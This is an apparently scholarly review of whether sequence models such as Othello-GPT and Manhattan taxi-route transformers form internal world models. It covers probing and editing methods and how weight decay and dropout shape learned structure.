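Edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but not how it computes one. In 2024, researchers who studied the network neuron by neuron concluded that it probably holds a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in an early layer that follows this rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when the disc on B4 was already the player's own, and later layers then have to correct the error.

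A person who knows Othello uses one rule for flipping discs everywhere on the board. If the network has hundreds of local rules instead, it might seem wrong to say it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues cite this work to support their own finding that sequence models rely on heuristics.

One reply is that the objection confuses the board with the method for computing it. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the layer where many neurons deal with legal moves, 913 of 2,048 neurons fitted such a tree well (R² above 0.7). The trees worked about as well when the questions used the board as decoded from the network by probes. The local rules therefore seem to operate on the internal board, and so help explain how the network uses its world model.

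Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one line of three squares that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons do what the trees describe, but the drop was smaller in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute.

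Another reply is that the architecture may not have allowed a tidy algorithm. A transformer cannot replay the game move by move, so it has to work out the board in a few parallel steps. Even ordinary addition looks like a mass of local checks when a circuit does it in parallel.

I think the first reply is right about whether a board exists, but the objection still matters for how far the board can be trusted. If the model learns a separate rule for each part of the board, it needs training examples from each part, and its rules may still be wrong in rare positions. If a world model consists of many small rules like these, a regulariser that penalises the weights could remove the rarely used ones and leave the rest intact, which would barely change the average probe score.

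### Testing behaviour alone

Behavioural tests avoid these questions about mechanisms. They compare the continuations of a sequence that the network accepts with those that are valid in the true world. The simplest, the next-token test, checks whether the network's most probable next token is valid. A model can pass this test almost every time with no information about the state, as the example of deep columns of discs showed.

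Vafa and colleagues therefore designed tests in 2024 that look further ahead. They work for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Let s be a sequence and ε a small threshold, which they usually set at 0.01. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above ε:

$$L^m(s) = \{a_1 \dots a_k : m(a_{j+1} \mid s\,a_1 \dots a_j) > \varepsilon \text{ for every } j < k\}$$

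The sequence compression test uses two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so L^m(s₁) and L^m(s₂) should be identical. To check this, the researchers sample 30 complete continuations after s₁ and test them after s₂. The pair fails if any token falls below the threshold.

The companion test, sequence distinction, uses two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations must be valid after one and invalid after the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats differently. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats differently that really are valid after one sequence and invalid after the other. A model that treats all states as the same would pass the compression test but have a recall of zero.

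For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned records of taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that give an origin, a destination and then each turn as a compass direction. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first dataset contained the shortest path between each pair of points. For the second, "noisy shortest paths", they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. They trained a separate transformer on each dataset and got these results.

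| Training data | Legal top prediction | Position read by linear probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two columns would suggest three good world models, and the shortest-paths model did find the shortest route 97% of the time, but the compression scores are very different from those in the first two columns. Scores can depend heavily on the length of the continuations compared. The random-walks model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next tokens and 50% when they compared full continuations.

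The detour test in the last column replaces some of the model's turns with other legal ones and checks whether it still produces a valid route to the destination. The two shortest-path models produced almost no valid routes when one turn in ten was replaced. The random-walks model did well until the detours became extreme. When three turns in four were replaced by the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid. A harsher version, which researchers have tried on chess models, searches for legal moves that lead the model to produce an illegal one.

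Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and adds real streets as the routes use them. When a route takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm invents the street that makes as many of the following turns as possible legal. The map drawn from 6,400 of the random-walks model's routes was full of impossible streets, some of which would need flyovers. When the researchers took routes from the true map and mislabelled turns at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a correct one that it occasionally transcribed wrongly.

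Results on Othello also depended on the type of training data. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 for compression when trained on random games and 0.00 when trained on championship games. With one move in ten replaced by another legal move, 97% of the first model's games were valid, compared with 5% of the second's. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain little evidence for distinguishing legal moves from good ones.

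Large language models also did poorly. On puzzles about how three people are seated, GPT-4 solved every example that had a single answer. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. They used prompts because they had no access to the models' probabilities. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

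Compression is a very strict test, which affects how a score of 0.50 should be interpreted. A pair fails if any turn falls below the threshold, and thirty continuations of 85 turns each contain 2,550 turns. If each turn had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, only about 8% of pairs would pass. A low score therefore shows that a model is unreliable somewhere along a long route, but not that it confused the two starting points.

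### The inductive-bias probe

The test that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025 measures what a network learns easily. They take the states of a proposed world model, such as Othello boards, and give each one a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on a few labelled sequences, record its answers on new sequences, and repeat this with many random labellings. If the network organises new learning around the board, two move lists that lead to the same board should always get the same answer. For different boards, the answers should agree only by chance. With m̂ for the fine-tuned network and φ(x) for the true state after sequence x, the two measures start from these probabilities:

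$$\text{respecting state: } P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguishing state: } 1 - P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big]$$

On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same, especially when they had the same legal moves. Architectures that scored higher also learned new tasks about the board better, such as judging which colour has more discs, so the scores have some practical value.

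Fine-tuning tends to build on the features that are easiest to use, and legal moves are bound to be prominent near the output of a network that predicts them. A low score therefore shows only that new learning does not build mainly on the board.

The orbital-mechanics experiment applies the same idea to physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, totalling 20 billion tokens. The state here is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When they fine-tuned the network on 100 datasets whose labels were simple functions of that state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also predicted force vectors for our solar system poorly after training on 1% of the true ones. One of the meaningless laws of gravity fitted to its answers made the force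 depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

A network can predict orbits well without using forces, just as Kepler described the planets' ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The test may also be harder than it looks, because the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network receives only positions, so it could have the right acceleration at every point and still get the force wrong. This may account for part of the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is still unclear why forces did not emerge.

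### The Manhattan dispute

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the random-walks taxi model, a transformer with 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. They concluded that the network has an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes fails to track its position on it, which is nearly the opposite of what Vafa and colleagues concluded.

They first averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. To read the taxi's position, they picked the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. This result was not very surprising by itself, because Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the position correctly 99% of the time.

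Beckmann and colleagues used a new kind of edit. They chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that are both one turn from the same destination but need different turns to reach it. Once the taxi arrived at X, they subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. The edit succeeded if the network's next turn was the one that leads from T to the destination. It succeeded in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. In a sample of 200 scenes, the success rate was 93% with the edit, 0% without it, and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

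Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network represents the streets that connect intersections. They inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%. Separate linear probes identified the next intersection correctly in 89.2% of cases at intersections they had not seen in training, compared with 0.03% when the targets were shuffled. The network also represents the compass direction to the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, at least 99.5% of the turns were still legal, but on the longest trips the share of routes that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

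Why would a network with such a map drive down streets that don't exist? Beckmann and colleagues' explanation starts from the way it stores positions. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If the signal for the true intersection has strength s, and the direction for another lies at an angle θ to it, the second also receives a signal of s cos θ. The true intersection's lead is only

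$$s\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The average angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space is 48°, so even without errors the neighbour's signal is about two thirds as strong as the correct intersection's. If s falls or random noise rises, the wrong intersection can have the strongest signal. Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, and the network can recover its position from its record of recent positions. But if the signal becomes very weak, an unrelated intersection can have the strongest signal, and the next turn may be illegal.

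Vafa and colleagues' tests make this failure more likely. For the map reconstruction, the origin and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. States with at least 60 turns taken and 20 still to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Overall, 8.5% of the test rides left the street network. A network that has lost track of its position would also make a different pattern of errors from randomly mislabelled turns, which may be why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the true map with such random errors added.

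Removing noise from the position signal just before an illegal turn cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size had much less effect. The compression test measured something similar. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, the network had placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

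This is strong evidence that the network represents most of the map and uses it. The evidence that losing track of position explains all of the failures is weaker. When the researchers added the correct position after every turn, the share of test rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with extreme detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The correction also supplied information that the network had failed to track itself. The network has a world model if that means a representation of the world that it uses, but not if it means accepting all valid routes and no others.

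Despite their dispute, both groups agree that the data matter a great deal. Beckmann and colleagues applied their tests to the noisy-shortest-paths model, which has the same architecture as the random-walks model.

| Measure | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits work in over half the scenes | 16.9% | 94.0% |
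| Next intersection named correctly by a probe | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose full set of legal turns is readable | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Long test rides that stay on real streets | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success with extreme detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The weaker model was trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, so a lack of training steps is unlikely to explain the gap. But its training repeated the same 1.7 billion tokens five times, while the random-walks model was trained once on 4.7 billion different ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of route type from that of route variety. Random walks probably help because they reach each intersection by many different paths, and a network that treats those paths alike can apply what it learns from one to the others.

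The 17.1% figure also depends on the method used to read the position. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe was right 92% of the time on the same model. Their probe could weight the activations in whatever way worked best, whereas Beckmann and colleagues used simple averages and required 90% accuracy at each intersection separately. The edits failed, which suggests that the lower figure is closer to what the network can use.

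### Comparing checkpoints and regularised models fairly

Studies of regularisation or early stopping compare two or more networks, and most of the problems above can make one network look worse for irrelevant reasons. The first precaution is to fit and tune a new probe for every network and every checkpoint. Two networks can represent the same board along different directions, and these directions can also drift during training, so a probe reused from another checkpoint measures how far they have moved. Tuning matters because weight decay, for example, may shrink a network's activations, and a probe with a fixed penalty on its weights would then score lower only because its inputs are smaller.

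The best layer to probe can also differ between models. Position was easiest to decode at layer 18 of 48 in the large random-walks taxi model, but at layer 40 in a narrower model with the same number of layers. A researcher who probed both at layer 18 would have concluded that the narrower model had a poor map, even though 99.7% of its intersections could be decoded. Researchers can avoid this error by probing every layer, choosing the best one on one set of data and reporting its score on another. Beckmann and colleagues followed the narrower model through training using the layers that worked best at the end, which may understate what the early checkpoints contained.

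A heavily regularised network often has a higher prediction loss, and a network that predicts worse will usually have a worse world model, so a lower probe score at the same training step may not be a specific effect of regularisation. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss tests whether the regulariser changed how the network predicts, not just how well. Comparing networks at the same step is also useful, but it measures the regulariser's overall effect, including any change in loss. Differences in training length can mislead in the same way. The narrower taxi model left the streets less often than the large one, but it had seen the data six times instead of once, so its size may not be the reason.

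Differences between random seeds can be as large as the effect of a training choice, so each setting needs several runs. *Refit the Probe* repeats its controls across three seeds. Beckmann and colleagues use the training history of a single run to conclude that the taxi model's abilities appear at different times.

Finally, the comparison needs a causal test, designed as carefully as the probe. Edits that are too weak or too strong fail even in a network that uses its map. In the large taxi model, success ranged from 49% to 93% depending on the strength of the two parts of the edit. Each network therefore needs its own search for the right strength, and a baseline measured without any edit to subtract from the result. The best direction for reading a state may also be the wrong one to edit. In the shortest-paths taxi model, a trained probe identified the position 92% of the time, compared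 with 54% for the simple averages. But edits along the probe's directions worked in 21% of scenes, compared with 36% for edits along the averages.

Even a careful causal test can give a different result from a probe. Between steps 30,000 and 300,000 of the narrower taxi model's training, the probe for the next intersection improved from 72% to 83%. Over the same period, the share of streets where inserting a position brought the correct next intersection into the top five fell from 59% to 32%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network had come to rely more on its record of past positions, which their edit did not supply. The edit results alone would have suggested that the map was disappearing, when the network was getting better at using it.

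## How weight decay and dropout affect learned structure

Weight decay contains no information about boards or streets. It can affect a world model only by making some settings of the weights more expensive than others. The argument that it should help has four premises:

1. Several internal solutions fit the same training data. Some amount to a list of memorised cases, while others compute the answers from an underlying structure.
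2. To be equally confident in its answers, a network may need much larger weights for one solution than for another.
3. Weight decay strengthens the solution that works with smaller weights.
4. When there are plenty of data, that is the structured solution.

Researchers have tested this argument mostly on arithmetic, where it is easy to tell memorising from calculating, and it holds up fairly well there. It is less convincing for maps, because a network may need about as much capacity to store a map as to store a list of streets.

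### Why a rule can cost less than a list

Researchers usually compare solutions by their squared norm, the sum of the squares of the weights. Suppose that memorising adds 2 to the squared norm for each training example, and that a general rule has a squared norm of 500 however many examples there are. With 100 examples, memorising has the smaller squared norm, at 200. With 1,000 examples, its squared norm rises to 2,000, four times the rule's. The two are equal at 250 examples.

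An L2 penalty of strength α adds this cost to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

At 1,000 examples, the penalty is 1,000α for the memorised list and 250α for the rule. Doubling α doubles both, so the rule's penalty stays smaller. In this example, the crossover stays at 250 examples for any α above zero.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory of training in which weight decay favours efficient circuits. In the paper, a circuit is any internal mechanism that produces an answer, and it is efficient if it gets large logits from small weights. Logits are the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Even when every answer is already correct, larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss, because a probability of 0.99 on the right token gives a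 lower loss than 0.9. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training settles where these two effects balance, with more efficient circuits supplying more of the network's output.

### Grokking and ungrokking

The competition between memorising a list and learning a rule is easiest to see in grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but failed on the rest of the table. After much more training, they began to get the rest right too.

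*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a network trained only on sums had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations. The training data contain no circle, so the learned circle resembles a simple world model.

Varma and colleagues argue that grokking happens when a general solution is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn. The network memorises first. As the general solution develops, training shifts weight to it from the memorised answers, and accuracy on new examples rises. They removed each condition in turn in a simulation with two hard-coded lookup tables. The general solution never took over when it was less efficient, and the network generalised without a delay when both solutions were equally quick to learn.

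They then measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given logit in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. These networks needed larger weights when there were more examples. To isolate the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the circular representation supplied over 95% of the size of the logits. The size of the weights these networks needed did not depend on the amount of data. However, the required size varied a great deal between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

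The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the other examples fell almost to zero, which they call "ungrokking". This differs from ordinary forgetting because the network received no new examples. The rule still gave the right answer to every remaining example, but memorising them now took smaller weights than the rule did, and weight decay favours smaller weights.

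Final accuracy after ungrokking depended sharply on the size of the remaining dataset and hardly at all on the strength of the weight decay, as in the case with 250 examples. Weight decay therefore does not always protect a learned rule. By the same logic, further training on a few hundred games could make a network with a good internal board replace it with a memorised list of those games. Nobody appears to have tried this on a board-game model while tracking the board with probes.

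Networks can also end up between memorising and generalising. Of 200 runs with datasets slightly larger than the estimated crossover size, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy. One network reached 83%, apparently because it used both solutions at once.

The main gap in the theory, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar, weaker tendency towards efficient solutions. If so, weight decay speeds up a process that would happen anyway.

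### Too little decay and too much

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, later trained transformers to do addition, multiplication and a quadratic operation modulo 97, using three model sizes and five weight decay strengths. All 15 combinations of size and decay eventually grokked, but the strength of the decay affected how soon they found the rule. The smallest model took about 157,000 steps with a decay of 0.1 and about 25,000 with a decay of 1.0.

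Stronger decay did not make the individual weight matrices simpler. Xu replaced the change in each matrix during training with an approximation of half the full rank, which keeps only the largest patterns in that change. After this, the smallest model got 67% of answers right when trained with a decay of 0.1, but only 3.5% with a decay of 1.0. Someone who measured structure by how well the weights compress could therefore conclude that strong decay had left less of it, although both networks were about 99% accurate before compression.

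With a wider range of strengths, Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found three outcomes:

| Weight decay | Outcome on modular arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | The networks memorise, and almost none grok |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | Nearly all grok, after 1,090 epochs at 0.1 and 83 at 2.0 |
| 10 | The network collapses, and all its attention heads behave identically |

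An epoch is one pass through the training data, and an attention head is one of the parallel units that carry out a transformer's attention step. The lower threshold, estimated from 210 runs, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. It applies to a fixed length of training, so a network below it might still grok with more training.

These thresholds depend on the architecture and optimiser. Verma found a threshold of 0.037 for an LSTM and 0.051 for a simple feed-forward network. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best decay for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5.0, which is 5,000 times the best value for a feed-forward network trained with plain gradient descent. The learning rates also differed, but weight decay still shrank the transformer's weights about 170 times as much per step. A decay of 0.1 can therefore be strong in one study and negligible in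 another.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why both extremes fail. They divide a network's output into patterns. Some patterns are easy to change by adjusting the weights, and others are hard. Let Λ measure how easy a pattern is to change. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting any pattern completely. For a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the share of a pattern that stays unfitted is

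$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

With a decay λ of 0.01, this share is 2% for an easy pattern (Λ = 1) and 50% for a hard one (Λ = 0.02). The network may already give the right answer to every training example, but the remaining error still produces gradients. These gradients make the patterns that the task requires easier to represent, so Λ grows for them. Weight decay shrinks Λ at the same time. The two effects balance at

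$$\Lambda_* = -\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + ay}$$

where y is the amount of the pattern in the correct answers and a is the strength of the feedback. If ay is 1, Λ settles at 0.90 with a decay of 0.1 and at 0.41 with a decay of 1. Suppose that the network needs a Λ of 0.5 to answer new examples correctly. It then generalises with the weaker decay but never does with the stronger one, however long it trains. With no decay there is no leftover error of this kind to drive the process.

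The theory predicts that, when decay is weak, the delay before generalisation is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern on an 84-by-90 grid of settings for a feed-forward network, and a smaller grid for a transformer gave similar results. Other studies match the prediction only roughly. In Xu's experiments, ten times the decay shortened the delay about sixfold, and in Verma's, twenty times the decay shortened it about thirteenfold. Both used AdamW and cross-entropy loss, which the derivation does not cover. The timing is also weak evidence for the mechanism, because linear models, which learn no internal features, can show the same pattern, as Pracher and colleagues note.

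### When the decay acts

A network that needs weight decay to learn a rule may not need it throughout training. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers to apply two operations in a row, chosen from eight that each rearranged 16 symbols in a fixed way. The training data contained 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations, and the test used the other 19. The test therefore shows whether a network has learned what each operation does or has memorised each pair separately.

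Training lasted 20,000 steps. When weight decay was active for only a quarter of that time, Ali made it four times as strong to keep the total the same.

| When weight decay was active | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.151 |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.151 |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.931 |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.735 |
| Throughout | 0.912 |

The total amount of decay does not determine the outcome. When decay began in the last quarter, the network had already trained for 15,000 steps without it, which normally leads to memorising. Decay still moved most of the accuracy to the general solution. Each figure is an average over three seeds, so the difference between 0.931 and 0.912 means little.

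Ali concludes that weight decay has no effect at the start because the memorising and general circuits are both still growing, and decay shrinks them equally. A finer experiment makes this hard to accept, since starting the 5,000-step decay window at step 400 instead of step 0 raised accuracy from 0.151 to 0.928. The two windows share 4,600 steps, so decay during those steps almost certainly has some effect.

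The early failure more likely happened because decay was too strong in the first few hundred steps. The windows used a decay of 0.004. In a separate experiment, Ali found that a constant decay of 0.003 or more left accuracy near chance for networks with these starting weights. Constant decay of 0.001 from the start was harmless. Stronger decay from the first step may stop useful structure from starting to form, so that the network memorises once the decay ends. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

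The effect persisted with a different optimiser and, more weakly, with four layers. It did not appear on modular arithmetic, where constant decay led to grokking five times as fast as decay in a window. These results show that two networks with the same nominal decay can learn different solutions, so a comparison of world models needs to report the schedule as well as the strength. They give little guidance on when to apply decay to a model of a game or a city.

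### A map can form without a penalty

In arithmetic, one rule can replace thousands of separate facts, but no rule determines which streets are on a map, so a network must memorise each one. It can memorise them in different ways. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues studied this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), using graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). They trained a network to predict which nodes are linked to a given node.

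Each node u has a vector Φ(u), called its embedding. A network could give the nodes arbitrary embeddings and store the links in a matrix W, which then works as a lookup table. Alternatively, it could arrange the embeddings so that linked nodes have similar vectors. The score for a link from u to v would then be one of these:

$$\text{lookup: } \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometry: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

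For nodes in a ring, a geometric solution can place the embeddings around a circle. Nodes two steps apart then have more similar embeddings than nodes six steps apart, although the network learned only from local facts and neither pair appears in the training data.

Such a map can be useful. In one experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs in which thousands of separate paths led out from a central node. The training data included all the links and the correct first step towards 75% of the endpoints. On some graphs, the transformer then chose the correct first step towards the other endpoints every time, even though they were several links away from that step. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, so that no geometry could form there, the network failed even after 50,000 epochs.

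To test whether regularisation was responsible, they trained a small network on a 15-node ring and rebuilt it so that it could use only the geometric part of its solution. They then calculated the margin, which is the smallest gap between the score of a true neighbour and the highest score of any non-neighbour. If the margin is positive, the geometry alone stores every link correctly. With no weight decay, no dropout and the small starting embeddings common in GPT models, the margin was 7.87, so the network had learned the geometry without explicit regularisation.

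With much larger starting embeddings and a lower learning rate, the margin was −0.75, and the embeddings showed no trace of the ring. Adding a weight decay of 10 to this setting restored the geometry. Dropout of 0.4 also helped, though less, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues raised the learning rate in that run too. Raising the learning rate alone had a similar effect, so it is unclear how much dropout contributed.

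Weight decay may have helped because the embeddings started large. Large random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network can use them as labels for a lookup table without changing them. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 10 shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. Over the 10,000 steps of training, this would reduce a weight that received no gradient to about 0.005% of its original size. The random labels almost disappear, leaving the embeddings that training has built up. If this explanation is right, decay would do little for a network whose embeddings started small, because there would be much less to remove.

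A preference for small weight norms does not explain why models learn a geometric solution instead of a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that, to separate neighbours from other nodes by a fixed amount, a lookup table needs a squared norm of at most the number of links, and a geometric solution needs at least the number of nodes. Storing each link in both directions doubles the lookup table's squared norm. A ring has as many links as nodes, so the two solutions have nearly the same norm. For Manhattan, with 9,846 streets and 4,580 intersections, geometry would reduce the squared norm by at most about half, and possibly not at all, because the number of nodes is only a minimum for the geometric solution.

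The geometry is also no easier to find than the lookup table. With frozen embeddings, a wide network learned the lookup table in two steps, whereas the geometry took 100 steps or more to form. The researchers partly attribute the geometry to gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, which emphasises a graph's large-scale patterns even in a two-layer network with no penalties. It remains unclear why deeper networks learn the geometry when a lookup table is available.

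### Dropout, noise and grid-like units

Dropout affects learned structure by adding noise rather than by limiting the size of the weights. For example, a later layer may need a signal of 1, while training switches off each unit with a probability of 0.1 and scales up the others to keep the average the same. If a single unit carries the signal, dropout makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.33. If ten units each carry a tenth of it, the standard deviation falls to 0.11. Dropout therefore favours spreading information across units. A fact stored that way uses more units, which could make it harder to keep thousands of similar facts distinct.

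The best-known evidence that such noise can change how a network represents space comes from neuroscience. Grid cells in mammals' brains fire when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places, which form a triangular lattice. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track its position from its speed and turning. Many units in a layer with dropout developed grid-like patterns, and the researchers found that regularisation was critical to their emergence.

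Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, obtained similar patterns without dropout. They added noise to the units and a penalty on unit activity, which was modelled on the energy that real neurons use. The grids did not appear without that penalty. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation*, showed that forcing unit activity to be positive favours triangular grids over other repeating patterns.

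All these networks were trained to report their position, so they would have represented it even without regularisation, which affected only the form of the representation. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained thousands of networks and found that most learned to track their position, but grid-like units appeared only under particular design choices. The way the researchers encoded position in the training targets was especially important. Because a network can track its position without grid-like units, counting them would be a poor test of its world model.

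Penalties on activity are related to sparsity penalties, which push many values to exactly zero. The most common kind, L1, adds the absolute values of the activations or weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \beta \sum_i |x_i|$$

An L2 penalty pulls a value toward zero in proportion to its size, so its pull on a value of 0.01 is a hundred times weaker than on a value of 1. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on both and can reduce the small one to exactly zero. An L1 penalty on activations might concentrate the state of each board square in a few units. That would make the board easier for a person to find, but a linear probe can already combine hundreds of units, so the probe's score might not change. If the penalty were too strong, the network would drop features that rarely help it predict. No experiments seem to have tested either effect on the internal board or map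 of a sequence model.

### What this implies for boards and streets

No published study appears to have varied weight decay or dropout on an Othello, chess or street-map model and then probed or edited the internal state. The tuning runs in a related study, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), include weight decays of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, but its networks are trained to output the board directly, so they cannot show whether weight decay affects a board representation that forms as a by-product.

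The closest weight decay sweep on a next-token model uses mazes. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), a transformer with 8 million parameters received a list of connections in a 10 × 10 maze, a start and a goal, and had to produce the path. Its accuracy on new mazes was 43.5% with a weight decay of 0.00001, 43.7% with 0.0001, 41.1% with 0.001 and 41.0% with 0.01. Stronger decay may have reduced accuracy slightly, but the difference could be noise. Changing the training objective had a far larger effect. A model of the same size trained to fill in masked parts of the path solved every 10 × 10 test maze.

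The maze results provide little evidence about world models, since the researchers measured only the paths and not the activations. All four weight decay values were also below the threshold of about 0.016 that Verma found for grokking with the same optimiser and learning rate, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Without a direct test, the best guide is where the norm-cost argument would apply. Othello-GPT's synthetic training set contains 20 million games, or about 1.2 billion moves. A network of its shape has roughly 25 million weights, far too few to memorise them all, so it has to learn something more general with or without weight decay. The championship dataset contains only about 8 million moves, which the network could realistically memorise, so weight decay could make a difference there. Training on the championship games also produced the less accurate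 internal board, which makes that dataset the more promising one for an experiment.

Decay could do harm when structure is useful only occasionally, as some of Othello-GPT's local rules seem to be. Suppose that a rule lowers the loss by an amount Δ on a share q of all moves and that its weights have a squared norm of c. Under an L2 penalty, the rule is worth keeping only if

$$q\,\Delta > \frac{\alpha}{2}\,c$$

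With illustrative values of Δ = 0.5, c = 2 and α = 0.001, the rule must matter in at least one move in 500 to survive. If α is ten times larger, the threshold rises to one move in 50. The strength of weight decay therefore determines what survives here, unlike in the choice between a list and a rule that both fit the data perfectly. An experiment would need to score rare positions separately to detect the loss of rules that seldom matter.

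Taxi models suggest another way a map could become coarser without an obvious loss of accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the Manhattan intersections by their legal turns into 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the internal direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If a regulariser penalised keeping thousands of directions distinct, the network would probably merge intersections within these groups first, because its next turns would still be legal.

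These predictions are weaker for large language models. Varma and colleagues point out that language requires many circuits, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, so training is not a simple competition between one memorised solution and one general one. Weight decay is also gentler in pretraining, where it also affects how efficiently a model uses compute. A decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.0003 shrinks weights about a third as fast per step as in the run where Xu's network took 157,000 steps to grok. If the delay grew in proportion, decay would need around half a million steps to replace a memorised solution with a general one.

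## Auxiliary losses that supply the true state of the world

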